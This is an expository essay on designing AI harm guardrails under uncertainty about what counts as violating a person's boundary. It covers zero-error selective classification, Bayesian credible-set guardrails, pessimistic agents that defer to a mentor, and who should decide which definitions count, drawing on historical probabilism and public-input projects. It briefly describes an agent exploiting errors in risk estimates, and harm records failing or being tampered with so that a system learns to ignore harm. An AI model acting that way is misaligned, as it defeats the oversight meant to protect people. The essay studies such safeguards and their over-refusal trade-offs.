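El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with guaranteed zero error can answer more cases. If a strategy answers a case on which two surviving hypotheses disagree, the one it contradicts might be true. The same argument applies to boundaries. If a rule permits an action that carving b flags, and b is the correct carving, the rule has permitted a violation. So any rule that is safe whichever member of B is correct must refuse everything the any-flag rule refuses. Designers who want fewer refusals have to remove carvings from the ensemble or give up this guarantee.

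The zero-error result doesn't require new cases to resemble the examples. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) let an adversary insert any cases it likes into a stream of ordinary ones, as long as the labels are correct. A learner that answers only when the surviving hypotheses agree still makes no errors. This matters for a system that searches for high-scoring plans, because the cases it produces are also far from random.

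The assumption of correct labels matters more. If people mistakenly label a real violation as harmless, the true hypothesis no longer fits the examples, and the strategy discards it. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener drop the assumption of noise-free data, but then guarantee only that the classifier matches the best hypothesis in the class on the cases it answers. If even that hypothesis misses the bus plan, matching it won't protect Ana from that plan.

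### How many cases remain answerable

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |F| is the number of hypotheses and m the number of examples. The examples and the new cases must be independent draws from the same source. With 20 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the strategy answers at least 98% of new cases, with 95% confidence. With 100 examples the figure is 83%.

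These numbers look far better than the 64% refusal rate for 20 carvings because each example can eliminate hypotheses that get it wrong. The plain any-flag rule eliminates nothing, so a carving that raises false alarms keeps raising them. Designers could do the same by labelling many actions and dropping every carving that misjudges one, but a single wrong label could then remove the correct carving.

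Certainty also requires more examples. The bound on how many are needed grows with |F| itself, rather than with the logarithm of |F| as in ordinary learning, where the classifier must always answer and may sometimes err. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that in the worst case this is unavoidable, up to constant factors. In their example, each hypothesis labels a different case positive and all others negative, so seeing a negative case eliminates only one hypothesis. An ensemble of 1,000 carvings that each flag a different unusual act would behave the same way, since learning that one of those acts is harmless would clear only that act.

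With an infinite class of hypotheses, coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the hypotheses are all the straight lines in a plane. They draw points at random from two arcs that bulge towards each other, and label the points by a line that passes between the arcs. Between any two neighbouring examples, the arc bulges slightly towards the other arc, and some line that fits all the examples cuts off that bulge. The lines that fit the examples therefore disagree about practically every new point, and the strategy gives no answer for those points, however many examples it is given.

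This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that straight-line classifiers can achieve useful coverage when the data come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped distributions. They also show that a program can apply the strategy without listing infinitely many lines. It adds the new point to the examples, once with each label, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two groups. If a line can do so with either label, the lines that fit the original examples disagree about the new point. A boundary system might similarly search for one admissible definition of the boundary that flags an action, instead of listing them all, though nobody has shown that such a search is easy for realistic boundaries.

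Whether an infinite class is manageable depends on what Goel and colleagues call its star number. This is the largest number s for which the class contains one hypothesis and s others that each differ from it on exactly one of s cases, with a different case for each. If the star number is finite, the learner declines a shrinking share of ordinary cases as it sees more of them, but if it is infinite, this is not guaranteed for every source of data.

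Carvings that differ only in how far from Ana's skin they place her boundary have a star number of 2. But suppose each carving forbids visits during one interval of the day, and any interval is possible. After any number of harmless visits, some short interval still contains the time of the next visit and none of the earlier ones, so the learner would have to refuse every visit at a new time. Goel and colleagues report that the star number is infinite for intervals and for most classes of interest.

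They offer a less cautious strategy for intervals. If a new case lies between two neighbouring examples with the same label, the learner gives it that label. Otherwise it declines. It declines far fewer ordinary cases this way, and it makes only a limited number of mistakes, because each one reveals an interval it didn't know about. In Ana's home, though, each such mistake could be a real violation, and somebody would have to tell the learner about it afterwards.

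Coverage can be substantial in practice. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, tested a related method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using an image encoder already trained on separate images. The method labelled a new image only if all classifiers that fitted a few labelled images, and whose scores changed no faster than a set limit, gave it the same label. With labels for 50 of the 10,000 test images, it could label up to 80% of the test images when it chose the 50 to lie close to as many others as possible. The figure was 51% when the 50 were chosen at random and 14% when they were chosen to be far apart.

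More labels didn't always help. On a collection of house-number photographs, raising the share of labelled images from 0.5% to 5% reduced coverage from 78% to 61% under the choice that performed best on CIFAR-10, because the new labels also changed the classifier and the limits used in the test. Khosravani stresses that the method certifies that the classifiers agree, and that agreement implies correctness only under further assumptions, such as a clear separation between classes in the encoder's representation.

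## A Bayesian test of which hypotheses are credible enough

A Bayesian method gives each hypothesis a weight, adjusts the weights as evidence arrives, and checks actions against only the hypotheses that still have enough weight to be credible. It falls between El-Yaniv and Wiener's method, which can discard the true hypothesis because of one wrong label, and the plain any-flag rule, which never discards a hypothesis.

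### A committee with one correct member

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) introduce their version by imagining a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. When somebody proposes an action, each member estimates the probability that it will cause harm.

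If the committee averages these estimates, the others can outweigh the correct member's. Suppose nine members put the probability of harm at 1%, and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 90%. The average is about 10%, so a committee that accepts risks of up to 20% would go ahead. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it can't underestimate the risk, because that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

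This is the any-flag rule with probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. Let C be the highest acceptable probability of harm, and say that a hypothesis flags an action if it gives harm a probability above C. The highest probability given by any hypothesis exceeds C exactly when at least one hypothesis flags the action.

Real hypotheses differ in plausibility. If any conceivable hypothesis were enough to block an action, the committee would have to forbid even sending Ana a text message, because under some hypothesis the message would kill her. The committee therefore needs a test of which hypotheses are credible enough to count.

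### The credible set

Each hypothesis starts with a prior, which is its probability before any evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The result is the posterior. To form the credible set, rank the hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest and keep the one in place n if

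P(n) ≥ α · (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. In words, a hypothesis stays if it holds at least a fraction α of the total mass down to and including itself. Here is an invented example with five hypotheses and their predictions about one action:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Total so far | Posterior ÷ total | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
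| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 1% |
| D | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 30% |
| E | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 90% |

The set contains A, B and C when α = 0.1, also includes D when α = 0.03, and contains all five when α = 0.005. The highest predicted risk in the set rises from 2% to 30% to 90%. If the limit is 5%, the system may act when α = 0.1 but not at the two smaller values. The average risk weighted by the posteriors is 3.3%, so a system that used the average would also act.

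The set always contains the leading hypothesis and is finite even if the designers started with infinitely many hypotheses, but it can still be large. If α = 0.0005 and the leading hypothesis has probability 0.60, the set may hold up to 800 others, since the remaining 0.40 can be split into 800 shares of 0.0005.

### How far the true hypothesis can fall

The highest prediction in the set is a safe estimate only if the set contains the true hypothesis. Unlucky data could exclude it, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads ten times in a row and looks biased. Bengio and colleagues bound how often this can happen by using the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior probability, 1/P(true).

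Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 90% of the time. Each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, so the inverse of the true hypothesis's probability starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of "fair" to 0.357 and raises the inverse to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.833 and lowers the inverse to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, and the average inverse is still 2. Whatever the hypotheses are, the inverse for the true one never rises on average, a property that makes it a supermartingale.

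A supermartingale that can't go below zero seldom grows very large. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If you could never expect to profit from holding the share, the chance that its price ever reaches 20 times what you paid is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise you could buy it, sell if it reached that price, and expect a profit even if you lost everything in all other cases. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

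This gives their main result. If

α < δ · (prior of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest prediction in the credible set.

With that probability, the posterior of the true hypothesis always stays above α. This keeps it in the credible set, because the running total in the set's definition is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α belongs to the set.

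The result covers the system's whole lifetime, however often it checks. It doesn't require independent observations, which matters because the system's actions influence what it observes next. But α may have to be very small. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and the designers want 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.0005, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 1 in 2,000 could block an action by itself. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so designers have to choose α for the least likely one they would still want protection from, and which one that is depends on who sets the priors.

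The condition cannot be relaxed much in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation is certain to be 1 under a false hypothesis but has a probability of only δ of being 1 under the true one. After that, the two hypotheses make the same predictions. If the first observation is 1 and the true hypothesis had a small prior, its posterior falls to roughly δ times that prior, and no later evidence can raise it.

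Another bound, for independent observations from one fixed source, doesn't use α. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, which in the table is D, at 0.04 × 30%. After enough observations, that hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an acting system's observations are rarely independent.

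### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a reward. The problem had ten arms, each with its own combination of ten possible features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, and random noise raised or lowered each reward. The agent could see each arm's features but not the list, and it initially considered all 1,024 possible lists equally likely.

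If a reward exceeded a fixed threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most lucrative arms were therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between a user's profits and safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and it ended early if a guardrail rejected every arm. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, each of which blocked an arm if its estimate of the risk exceeded the limit C:

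- The credible-set guardrail used the highest prediction in the credible set.
- The product guardrail used the prediction of the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm.
- The averaging guardrail used the posterior-weighted average of all predictions.
- The cheating guardrail used the prediction of the true hypothesis, which a real system wouldn't know.

With α close to 0, the credible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, even when C was fairly high. Few episodes ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 reward began to fall because early explosions ended episodes before the agent could use its remaining turns. Intermediate values of α produced results much like the averaging guardrail's, sometimes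 better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions.

The averaging guardrail had no explosions when C was small but many when C was larger, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail. The product guardrail was about as conservative as the credible-set guardrail with a low α, although the game violated its assumption of independent observations. At C = 0.1, even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of an explosion.

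The theorem doesn't help much in choosing α here. The true list had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. But when Bengio and colleagues let an agent pick arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, they found that for larger α the highest prediction in the set was at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed.

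But the good overall figure came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an estimate that was too low. A designer who measured only how often the guardrail erred on the side of caution could miss that it was failing on the actions that mattered most.

The game is also a favourable setting for the method. The agent's list of hypotheses included the true one, the computer could go through all 1,024, and every reward gave evidence about which was true. By stopping, the agent lost only reward, whereas in other settings refusing to act may itself be dangerous.

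### What evidence can settle about carvings

Bengio and colleagues remark that a system with a probability distribution over interpretations of a safety rule would avoid committing to a wrong interpretation. They concentrate on uncertainty about the world, though, and carvings differ from theories of the world in an important way. For two carvings b₁ and b₂ and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(b₁ | D) / P(b₂ | D) = [P(b₁) / P(b₂)] × [P(D | b₁) / P(D | b₂)].

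Evidence changes the relative weight of the carvings only through the last factor, which compares how well each predicted the data. Suppose the system deletes an appointment from Ana's phone, and she misses the visit. One carving includes only her body in her boundary, while another also includes her phone. The deletion is a violation only under the second, but both make the same predictions about everything a camera could record. The last factor is therefore 1, and years of such recordings would leave the carvings at the relative weight the designers gave them.

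This helps Ana if the phone carving is correct and started with a reasonable prior, because ordinary data will never remove it from the credible set. But ordinary data will never remove a foolish carving either, so the set only reflects the designers' opinion about which carvings were plausible.

Labelled judgements can separate the phone carving from the body carving. Suppose people label cases like the deleted appointment "violation" or "harmless", and each label agrees with the correct carving 90% of the time. Each "violation" label then multiplies the odds of the phone carving against the body carving by 9. If the phone carving starts at 0.01 and the body carving at 0.99, three such labels raise the phone carving's probability to 0.08, then 0.45, then 0.88. A later mistaken label would reduce the phone carving's weight without eliminating it, which is an improvement on El-Yaniv and Wiener's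 method.

But this calculation assumes that one of the candidate definitions is correct. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and a learner that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The learner assigns almost all its probability to one hypothesis, later almost all to the other, and keeps alternating forever.

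Something similar could happen if people disagree about Ana's boundary. Say half of labellers think a software update to her phone is a violation and half think it is harmless, while one carving predicts "violation" 90% of the time and the other 10%. After 100 labels, a surplus of ten in one direction would be ordinary, and it would put the odds at more than three billion to one. With α = 0.0005, a surplus of four is enough to remove the losing carving from the credible set. The system would then be nearly certain of one carving even though opinion was evenly split. On Fine's view of vagueness, no carving has to be the correct one, so the theorem's condition about the prior of the true hypothesis has nothing to refer to.

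The credible set also lacks a useful property of the plain any-flag rule, under which adding a carving can never permit anything new. Suppose hypothesis D in the table is a carving, which is in the set when α = 0.03, and somebody replaces it with two differently worded copies that have a posterior of 0.02 each. Each copy's posterior is only about 2% of the combined posterior of itself and the hypotheses ranked above it, so both copies drop out, and the system may do things that D used to forbid. Designers who use a credible set would need to merge carvings that always give the same verdict before ranking them.

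### Harm and the record of harm

Labels also introduce a new pair of hypotheses that evidence may fail to separate. Bengio and colleagues consider a system that learns about harm from some recording process. The signal it receives could mean that harm has occurred, or only that somebody or something recorded harm. As long as the recording process works, the two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, so their relative weight stays at the prior.

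If the process fails, the signal follows the record, as the incorrect "recorded harm" hypothesis predicts. The correct "actual harm" hypothesis then loses weight, perhaps dramatically. Bengio and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't expect the correct hypothesis to prevail on its own, even if every record so far has been accurate.

This could happen without any tampering. Suppose Ana provides the labels by answering each evening whether anyone interfered with her things. Her memory is poor, so she often won't remember an appointment that was deleted from her phone. Unless the hypothesis "a violation is whatever crosses Ana's boundary" came with a good account of how she forgets, "a violation is whatever Ana reports" would predict her answers better, and the system would learn to treat deletions as harmless.

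A small α offers some protection. As α approaches 0, the probability that both hypotheses stay in the credible set while the recording process works approaches 1. If the "actual harm" hypothesis also treats interference with the record as harmful, it will flag the first attempt to interfere, and the system can refuse. The protection covers only the first failure, because the theorem assumes that the data come from the true process, and after a failure they don't. It also covers only failures that the system can foresee as results of its own actions, so it doesn't cover Ana's forgetfulness.

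### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, base a safety guarantee on hypotheses that evidence can't separate. Their agent learns by reinforcement, which means it tries to get as much reward as possible over time. It assigns a posterior probability to each model in a set of possible models of the world. Starting with the most probable, it adds models until their combined posterior exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With the five posteriors in the table, the agent includes three models at β = 0.9, four at β = 0.98 and all five at β = 0.995.

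Nobody gives this agent a definition of harm. Cohen and Hutter prove instead that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The proof considers, for any such event, a "doom model" that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever:

1. Until the event occurs, the doom model and the true model predict the same observations, so their relative weight stays at the prior.
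2. If β is high enough, the doom model is therefore very likely to remain among the models the agent consults.
3. Any policy that causes the event at once then has a worst-case value of zero.
4. The agent prefers any policy with a higher worst-case value. If there is none, it asks a mentor to choose the action.

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

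1 − (1 − β) / (prior of the doom model).

If the doom model has a prior of 0.01, 95% confidence requires β = 0.9995. The agent may then ignore 0.0005 of the posterior, which equals the limit on α in the earlier example.

This would help with harms that nobody thought to list. The message telling Ana's friend that Ana no longer needs lifts was not a violation under any of her four carvings, but if nobody had ever sent such a message, a pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to do so. The agent doesn't need a carving for the message as long as its set of models includes one that detects the event. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within given limits of time and memory.

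The guarantee covers useful events as well as harmful ones. The first booking at a new clinic is as unprecedented as the message to the friend, so the agent would avoid that too. If the mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe, makes the booking and rewards continue, the doom model for that event has made a false prediction and the agent can discard it. The same happens if the mentor once cancels Ana's lift by mistake and rewards continue, so the guarantee depends on the mentor's conduct.

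To decide when to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would obtain. It lets the mentor choose if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero.

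The agent can act differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is. But as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided again that a program within the limits can recognize such actions.

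These results are about an idealized agent that is tractable only with very simple sets of models. The performance results apply in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The 2024 guardrail has similar gaps. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems: how to compute the posteriors, how to find the most cautious credible theory at the moment of decision, and how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimated risk. They also don't know how to limit excessive caution, but suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a plausible approach.

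### Several readings of one named harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how probable statements in ordinary language are, given its data. The paper calls the system disinterested because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. When people describe a harmful event in a sentence, the system's posterior can divide probability among several readings of that sentence.

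The guardrail compares the predicted probability of the harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

rise = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld).

If the rise reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The same test can screen proposed actions, as long as refusing is the safer choice.

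Suppose the named harm is "somebody violates Ana's boundary", and the proposed action is to delete an entry from her phone. Without the deletion, the probability of a violation is 1%, whether her boundary includes the phone or only her body. The deletion raises it to 90% on the phone reading and leaves it at 1% on the body reading. If the phone reading has a posterior of 0.1, the combined probability is 9.9% and the log-odds rise by 2.4. If its posterior is only 0.001, the combined probability is 1.09% and the log-odds rise by 0.09. With a threshold of 1 for the rise, the guardrail blocks the deletion in the first case and permits it in the second. A guardrail using a credible set with α = 0.0005 would block it in both cases, because the set would include the phone reading each time.

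This guardrail therefore averages over the hypotheses instead of using the credible one that assigns the highest risk. An advantage of averaging for carvings is that splitting a reading into several wordings makes no difference, because their weights add up to the original weight. The average can also be stricter than it first appears, because an unlikely reading matters more when the named harm would otherwise be rare. If the background risk is one in a million instead of 1%, the phone reading at 0.001 raises the log-odds by 6.8, far above the threshold.

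All of this requires the predictor to keep some weight on the dangerous reading. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement semantic coverage. The predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out. They assume that enough data and computing power will produce semantic coverage, and they support the assumption with informal arguments. A word has to fit its paraphrases, translations, implications and contradictions all at once, which makes an unintended meaning hard to maintain. They recommend testing the assumption on any real system, for instance by checking whether a paraphrase changes the prediction.

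Their design also addresses part of the recording problem. The system stores "Ana said that nobody had interfered with her phone" as a fact about what Ana said. Whether anybody interfered with the phone is a separate statement with its own probability, which the system must consider when explaining her remark. The system could then learn that Ana forgets things and stop treating her silence as proof that nothing happened.

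The argument for the predictor's accuracy covers only statements that are definitely true or false, such as "Somebody deleted an entry from Ana's phone." The statement "Ana's phone lies inside her boundary" may not be definitely true or false, and if it isn't, the argument gives no reason to trust the weight the predictor assigns to it.

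## Who decides which definitions count as plausible

Ordinary evidence can't distinguish a sound definition of a boundary from a foolish one, so people have to choose which definitions count as plausible. Because the rule forbids any action that even one of those definitions counts as a violation, choosing them amounts to a veto over what the system does.

### Admission as a veto

Some forbidden actions have only one carving against them. For a carving c, they are

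{a : V_c(a) = 1, and V_b(a) = 0 for every other b in B}.

Whoever decides whether c is in the ensemble decides whether these actions are allowed. In Ana's case, carving 2 is the only one that flags hiding her car keys, so a designer who dropped it would leave the system free to hide them. Carving 3 is the only one that flags texting her for permission, so dropping it would allow the text, but it would also allow the system to delete her hospital appointments. Dropping carving 4 would change nothing in the table, because carving 2 also flags the uninvited entry.

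Adding one carving to the list forbids every action that only that carving flags, so people with something at stake have a reason to fight over the list. A company that earns a fee for each hospital admission it prevents would gain by leaving out the phone carving. Ana's brother, who resents paying for taxis, could propose a carving that puts the household's savings inside his own boundary. The system could then no longer book Ana a taxi to the hospital unless he agreed. Both the company and the brother might sincerely believe that their choice of carvings is right.

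A project therefore has to settle who may propose a carving, what test it must pass, and who decides whether it passed when people disagree. Different people can do each job. For example, Ana might propose the phone carving, the test might be whether five neurologists find it reasonable, and a judge might decide whether enough of them do. Catholic moral theologians argued over very similar questions from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, and their debate is still the most developed one.

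### Four rules for a doubtful conscience

The theologians wanted to advise people, and the priests who heard their confessions, on questions that divided learned opinion, such as whether a merchant's contract was usury. They called an opinion "probable" if enough reasons or authorities supported it for a sensible person to accept it. As Schuessler (2026) explains in *Probabilitas*, an opinion and its opposite could both be probable in this sense, even when one was more probable than the other. The "safer" opinion was that the act was sinful, since a person who followed it ran no risk of committing that sin.

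The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* describes the main answers to the question of when a person may do what a credible opinion calls sinful. The table lists these answers, with a counterpart of each for carvings.

| System | When a person may take the less safe course | Counterpart for carvings |
|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | Never, as long as a credible opinion calls the act sinful | Refuse if any admitted carving flags the action |
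| Probabiliorism | If the permissive opinion is more probable than the safer one | Permit if the case for the carvings that pass the action is stronger |
| Probabilism | If the permissive opinion is solidly probable, even if the safer one is more so | Permit if any well-supported carving passes the action |
| Laxism | If the permissive opinion is even slightly probable | Permit if any carving with the slightest support passes the action |

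The any-flag rule is thus a form of tutiorism, which permits an action only if every admitted opinion permits it. Probabilism permits an action if at least one admitted opinion does. It has the same structure as the loophole that the rule is meant to close, in which a system looks for *some* b with V_b(a) = 0. Each newly admitted opinion therefore widens what a probabilist may do and narrows what a tutiorist may do. If the standard of plausibility is low, probabilism permits almost anything and tutiorism almost nothing.

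Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, gave probabilism its classic formulation in the 1570s, and by the middle of the next century almost all Iberian scholastics had accepted it. They still attached conditions, including consistency, which the Catholic Encyclopedia illustrates with a priest who is unsure whether Friday, a day without meat, has ended. If he eats meat because Friday is probably over, he can't also put off his Friday prayers because it probably isn't.

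Probabilists also limited where their doctrine applied. Schuessler notes that a great risk to body or soul could override the licence to follow a less probable opinion. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, they also excluded cases that concern another person's established rights. An AI system that deletes Ana's appointments puts her rights at risk, so even a probabilist would have had grounds to demand the safer course. This gives the any-flag rule some support from its historical opponents. However, the exclusion covers only rights that are already established, and the carvings differ on whether Ana's phone falls under one.

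### Reasons, authorities and one serious author

Medina held that an opinion is probable if wise men uphold it and the best arguments support it. Later writers distinguished intrinsic probability, which comes from the strength and number of the known reasons for an opinion, from extrinsic probability, which comes from its acceptance by other competent people. The phone carving has some support of each kind. One reason for it is that Ana's phone does for her what memory does for others. It also has some support from authority, since Clark and Chalmers argued for something similar in the case of Otto's notebook.

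Outsiders can count authorities more easily than they can weigh reasons, so theologians had to say how many authorities were enough. The Catholic Encyclopedia gives the prevailing view among probabilists as five or six theologians of notable learning and prudence who reached the opinion independently, though a single theologian of very exceptional standing could also be enough. Writers who merely collected other people's opinions didn't count. The same precaution makes sense for an ensemble, because ten experts who all repeat one textbook are no better than ten wordings of the same definition.

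The mathematician Blaise Pascal made this last idea notorious in his *Provincial Letters*, eighteen pamphlets against the Jesuits that he published under a false name in 1656 and 1657. In the fifth letter, a friendly Jesuit explains that one serious theologian can make an opinion probable. The narrator concludes that such a man could turn people's consciences upside down whenever he liked, and they would always be safe in following him. Pascal was writing satire, and careful probabilists required more than a theologian having published the opinion. Pope Alexander VII condemned the letters in 1657.

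Yet some of the laxity that Pascal mocked was real, and the same pope acted against it. In 1665 he condemned a list of propositions, which appears in English in Catholic Fidelity's *sources of catholic dogma 1100-1200*. One was that a book by a young or modern author makes its opinion probable as long as nobody has shown that the Holy See rejected it. By that standard, the absence of a condemnation would count as support. In March 1679 Innocent XI condemned the further claim that people always act prudently when they rely on a probability "however slight".

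In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme too. John Sinnich, an Irish theologian at Louvain, had taught that a person may not follow even the most probable of the probable opinions in favour of liberty. Papal condemnations aren't arguments and don't settle what rule machines should follow, but they help to show how strict the any-flag rule is. It is as strict as Sinnich's teaching only if the ensemble admits practically every conceivable definition. With a demanding test for admission, it is closer to the moderate tutiorism that some theologians went on defending after 1690.

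The Holy See also had to decide what to do about the positions in between. According to Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*, the 1679 decree ends by ordering theologians not to censure propositions that Catholics still disputed until the Holy See had judged them. A year later, according to *Christian Moral Principles*, the Holy See let both probabilism and probabiliorism stand without adopting either, which shows that a dispute can stay open even when it has a final judge.

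Control over who could publish also mattered. The Jesuit Tirso González wrote a defence of probabiliorism in the early 1670s, but the head of his order refused to let him publish it. The book appeared in 1694, seven years after González had become head of the order himself. If an opinion gains standing from the authors who hold it, a superior who can keep a book out of print can also keep an opinion from becoming probable. An AI company that employs most of the experts on its own systems would have much the same power over which definitions count as plausible.

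### Designers, experts, affected people and courts

A company's designers know best what its system can compute, but they are also worse off each time it refuses to act. Outside experts don't have that particular conflict of interest, but choosing them is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* reports that medieval scholars, who had the same trouble, often couldn't agree on whose opinion weighed more, or on whether enough leading experts backed a claim for it to count as probable.

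Scholastic authors also gave no weight to the opinions of uneducated people, except on matters of plain observation, where they were as competent as anyone. Expertise came from a university or from training under a master. Excluding the uneducated could serve the powerful. Schuessler reports that in 1648 Juan de Solórzano Pereira used probabilism to justify Spain's continued presence in the Americas. Most people under Spanish rule had little chance of becoming authorities whose disagreement would count.

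Such a test would have given Ana little say, although she knows better than any neurologist how losing an entry from her phone affects her day. Affected people should at least be able to propose definitions. But if their definitions were accepted without review, Ana's brother could put the savings off limits, and the person who declared a whole American state to be her membrane would have a veto over everyone in it.

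A court is better placed to judge between Ana and her brother. It hears both sides, gives reasons that others can criticize, and can draw on earlier decisions about property and privacy. But courts usually wait until somebody brings a case, which may be after the harm, and Ana might not remember that she has anything to complain about. Courts could review disputes over which definitions to admit, but they would probably be a poor source of new ones.

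A numerical threshold, like the α that determines which hypotheses stay in a credible set, can replace a judge only after somebody has chosen the number and the starting probabilities. In the 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues, the threshold that separates a dangerous predictor from an acceptable one comes from a parameter that the theory takes as given. One can calculate what follows from a chosen level of risk, but people still have to choose that level.

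### What studies of public input have tried

Public deliberation could spread this power more widely, and AI developers have tried limited versions of it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a project in which the company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the project produced 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes and a "constitution" of 75 clauses. The researchers then used this constitution to train a model.

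*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this procedure is a form of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The objection is serious for carvings. If one person in fifty depends on a phone as Ana does and the other forty-nine vote against the phone carving, the majority would remove the protection that the any-flag rule was supposed to preserve for people like her.

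Asking voters whether a reasonable person could draw the boundary there would be better than asking whether they would draw it there themselves. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used a similar distinction in two surveys. In the first, 51 people compared two AI-generated constitutions and said which they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI across the United States. In the second, 50 people each judged six principles, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether it would be appropriate for the general population. Someone who disagreed with a principle but called it appropriate would be accepting it as legitimate without sharing it. Voters under the any-flag rule need to be able to do the same with definitions.

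Who is consulted also affects the model. The sortition study trained versions of a small language model on ratings from differently composed groups and evaluated them against the 75 clauses. Sortition means drawing a panel by lot, in this case to resemble the US adult population. A version trained on such a panel's ratings ranked first under all five methods of combining the results, ahead of one trained on ratings from the full pool. Another language model judged the versions, so the result depends on how well that model interpreted the clauses.

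OpenAI has sought public input on a larger document, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. When a model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

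Researchers and an automated process turned these disagreements into proposals. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the rejected proposals included custom political content and erotica, which OpenAI considered too risky. Rejecting them may have been wise, since participants had judged each answer separately without weighing effects on a whole society. But although the public supplied the judgments, OpenAI wrote the test and settled the disputes. OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

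### A test for lasting disagreement

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a fuller procedure, intended for publicly backed national models such as a Danish one. Their constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision keeps its minority version in the document, with the same standing as the main one. Any participant may propose contested status, and a committee grants it if the disagreement

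- persists after informed deliberation,
- belongs to a group of people and not just to individuals, and
- concerns values, not facts that evidence could settle.

The proposer has to show that all of these criteria are met. With small changes, they would make a reasonable test for deciding which carvings to admit. The phone carving would probably pass if people with poor memories counted as a group, but not if the committee treated it as Ana's private wish. The taxi veto would be less likely to pass, unless other people who share a household budget supported the brother.

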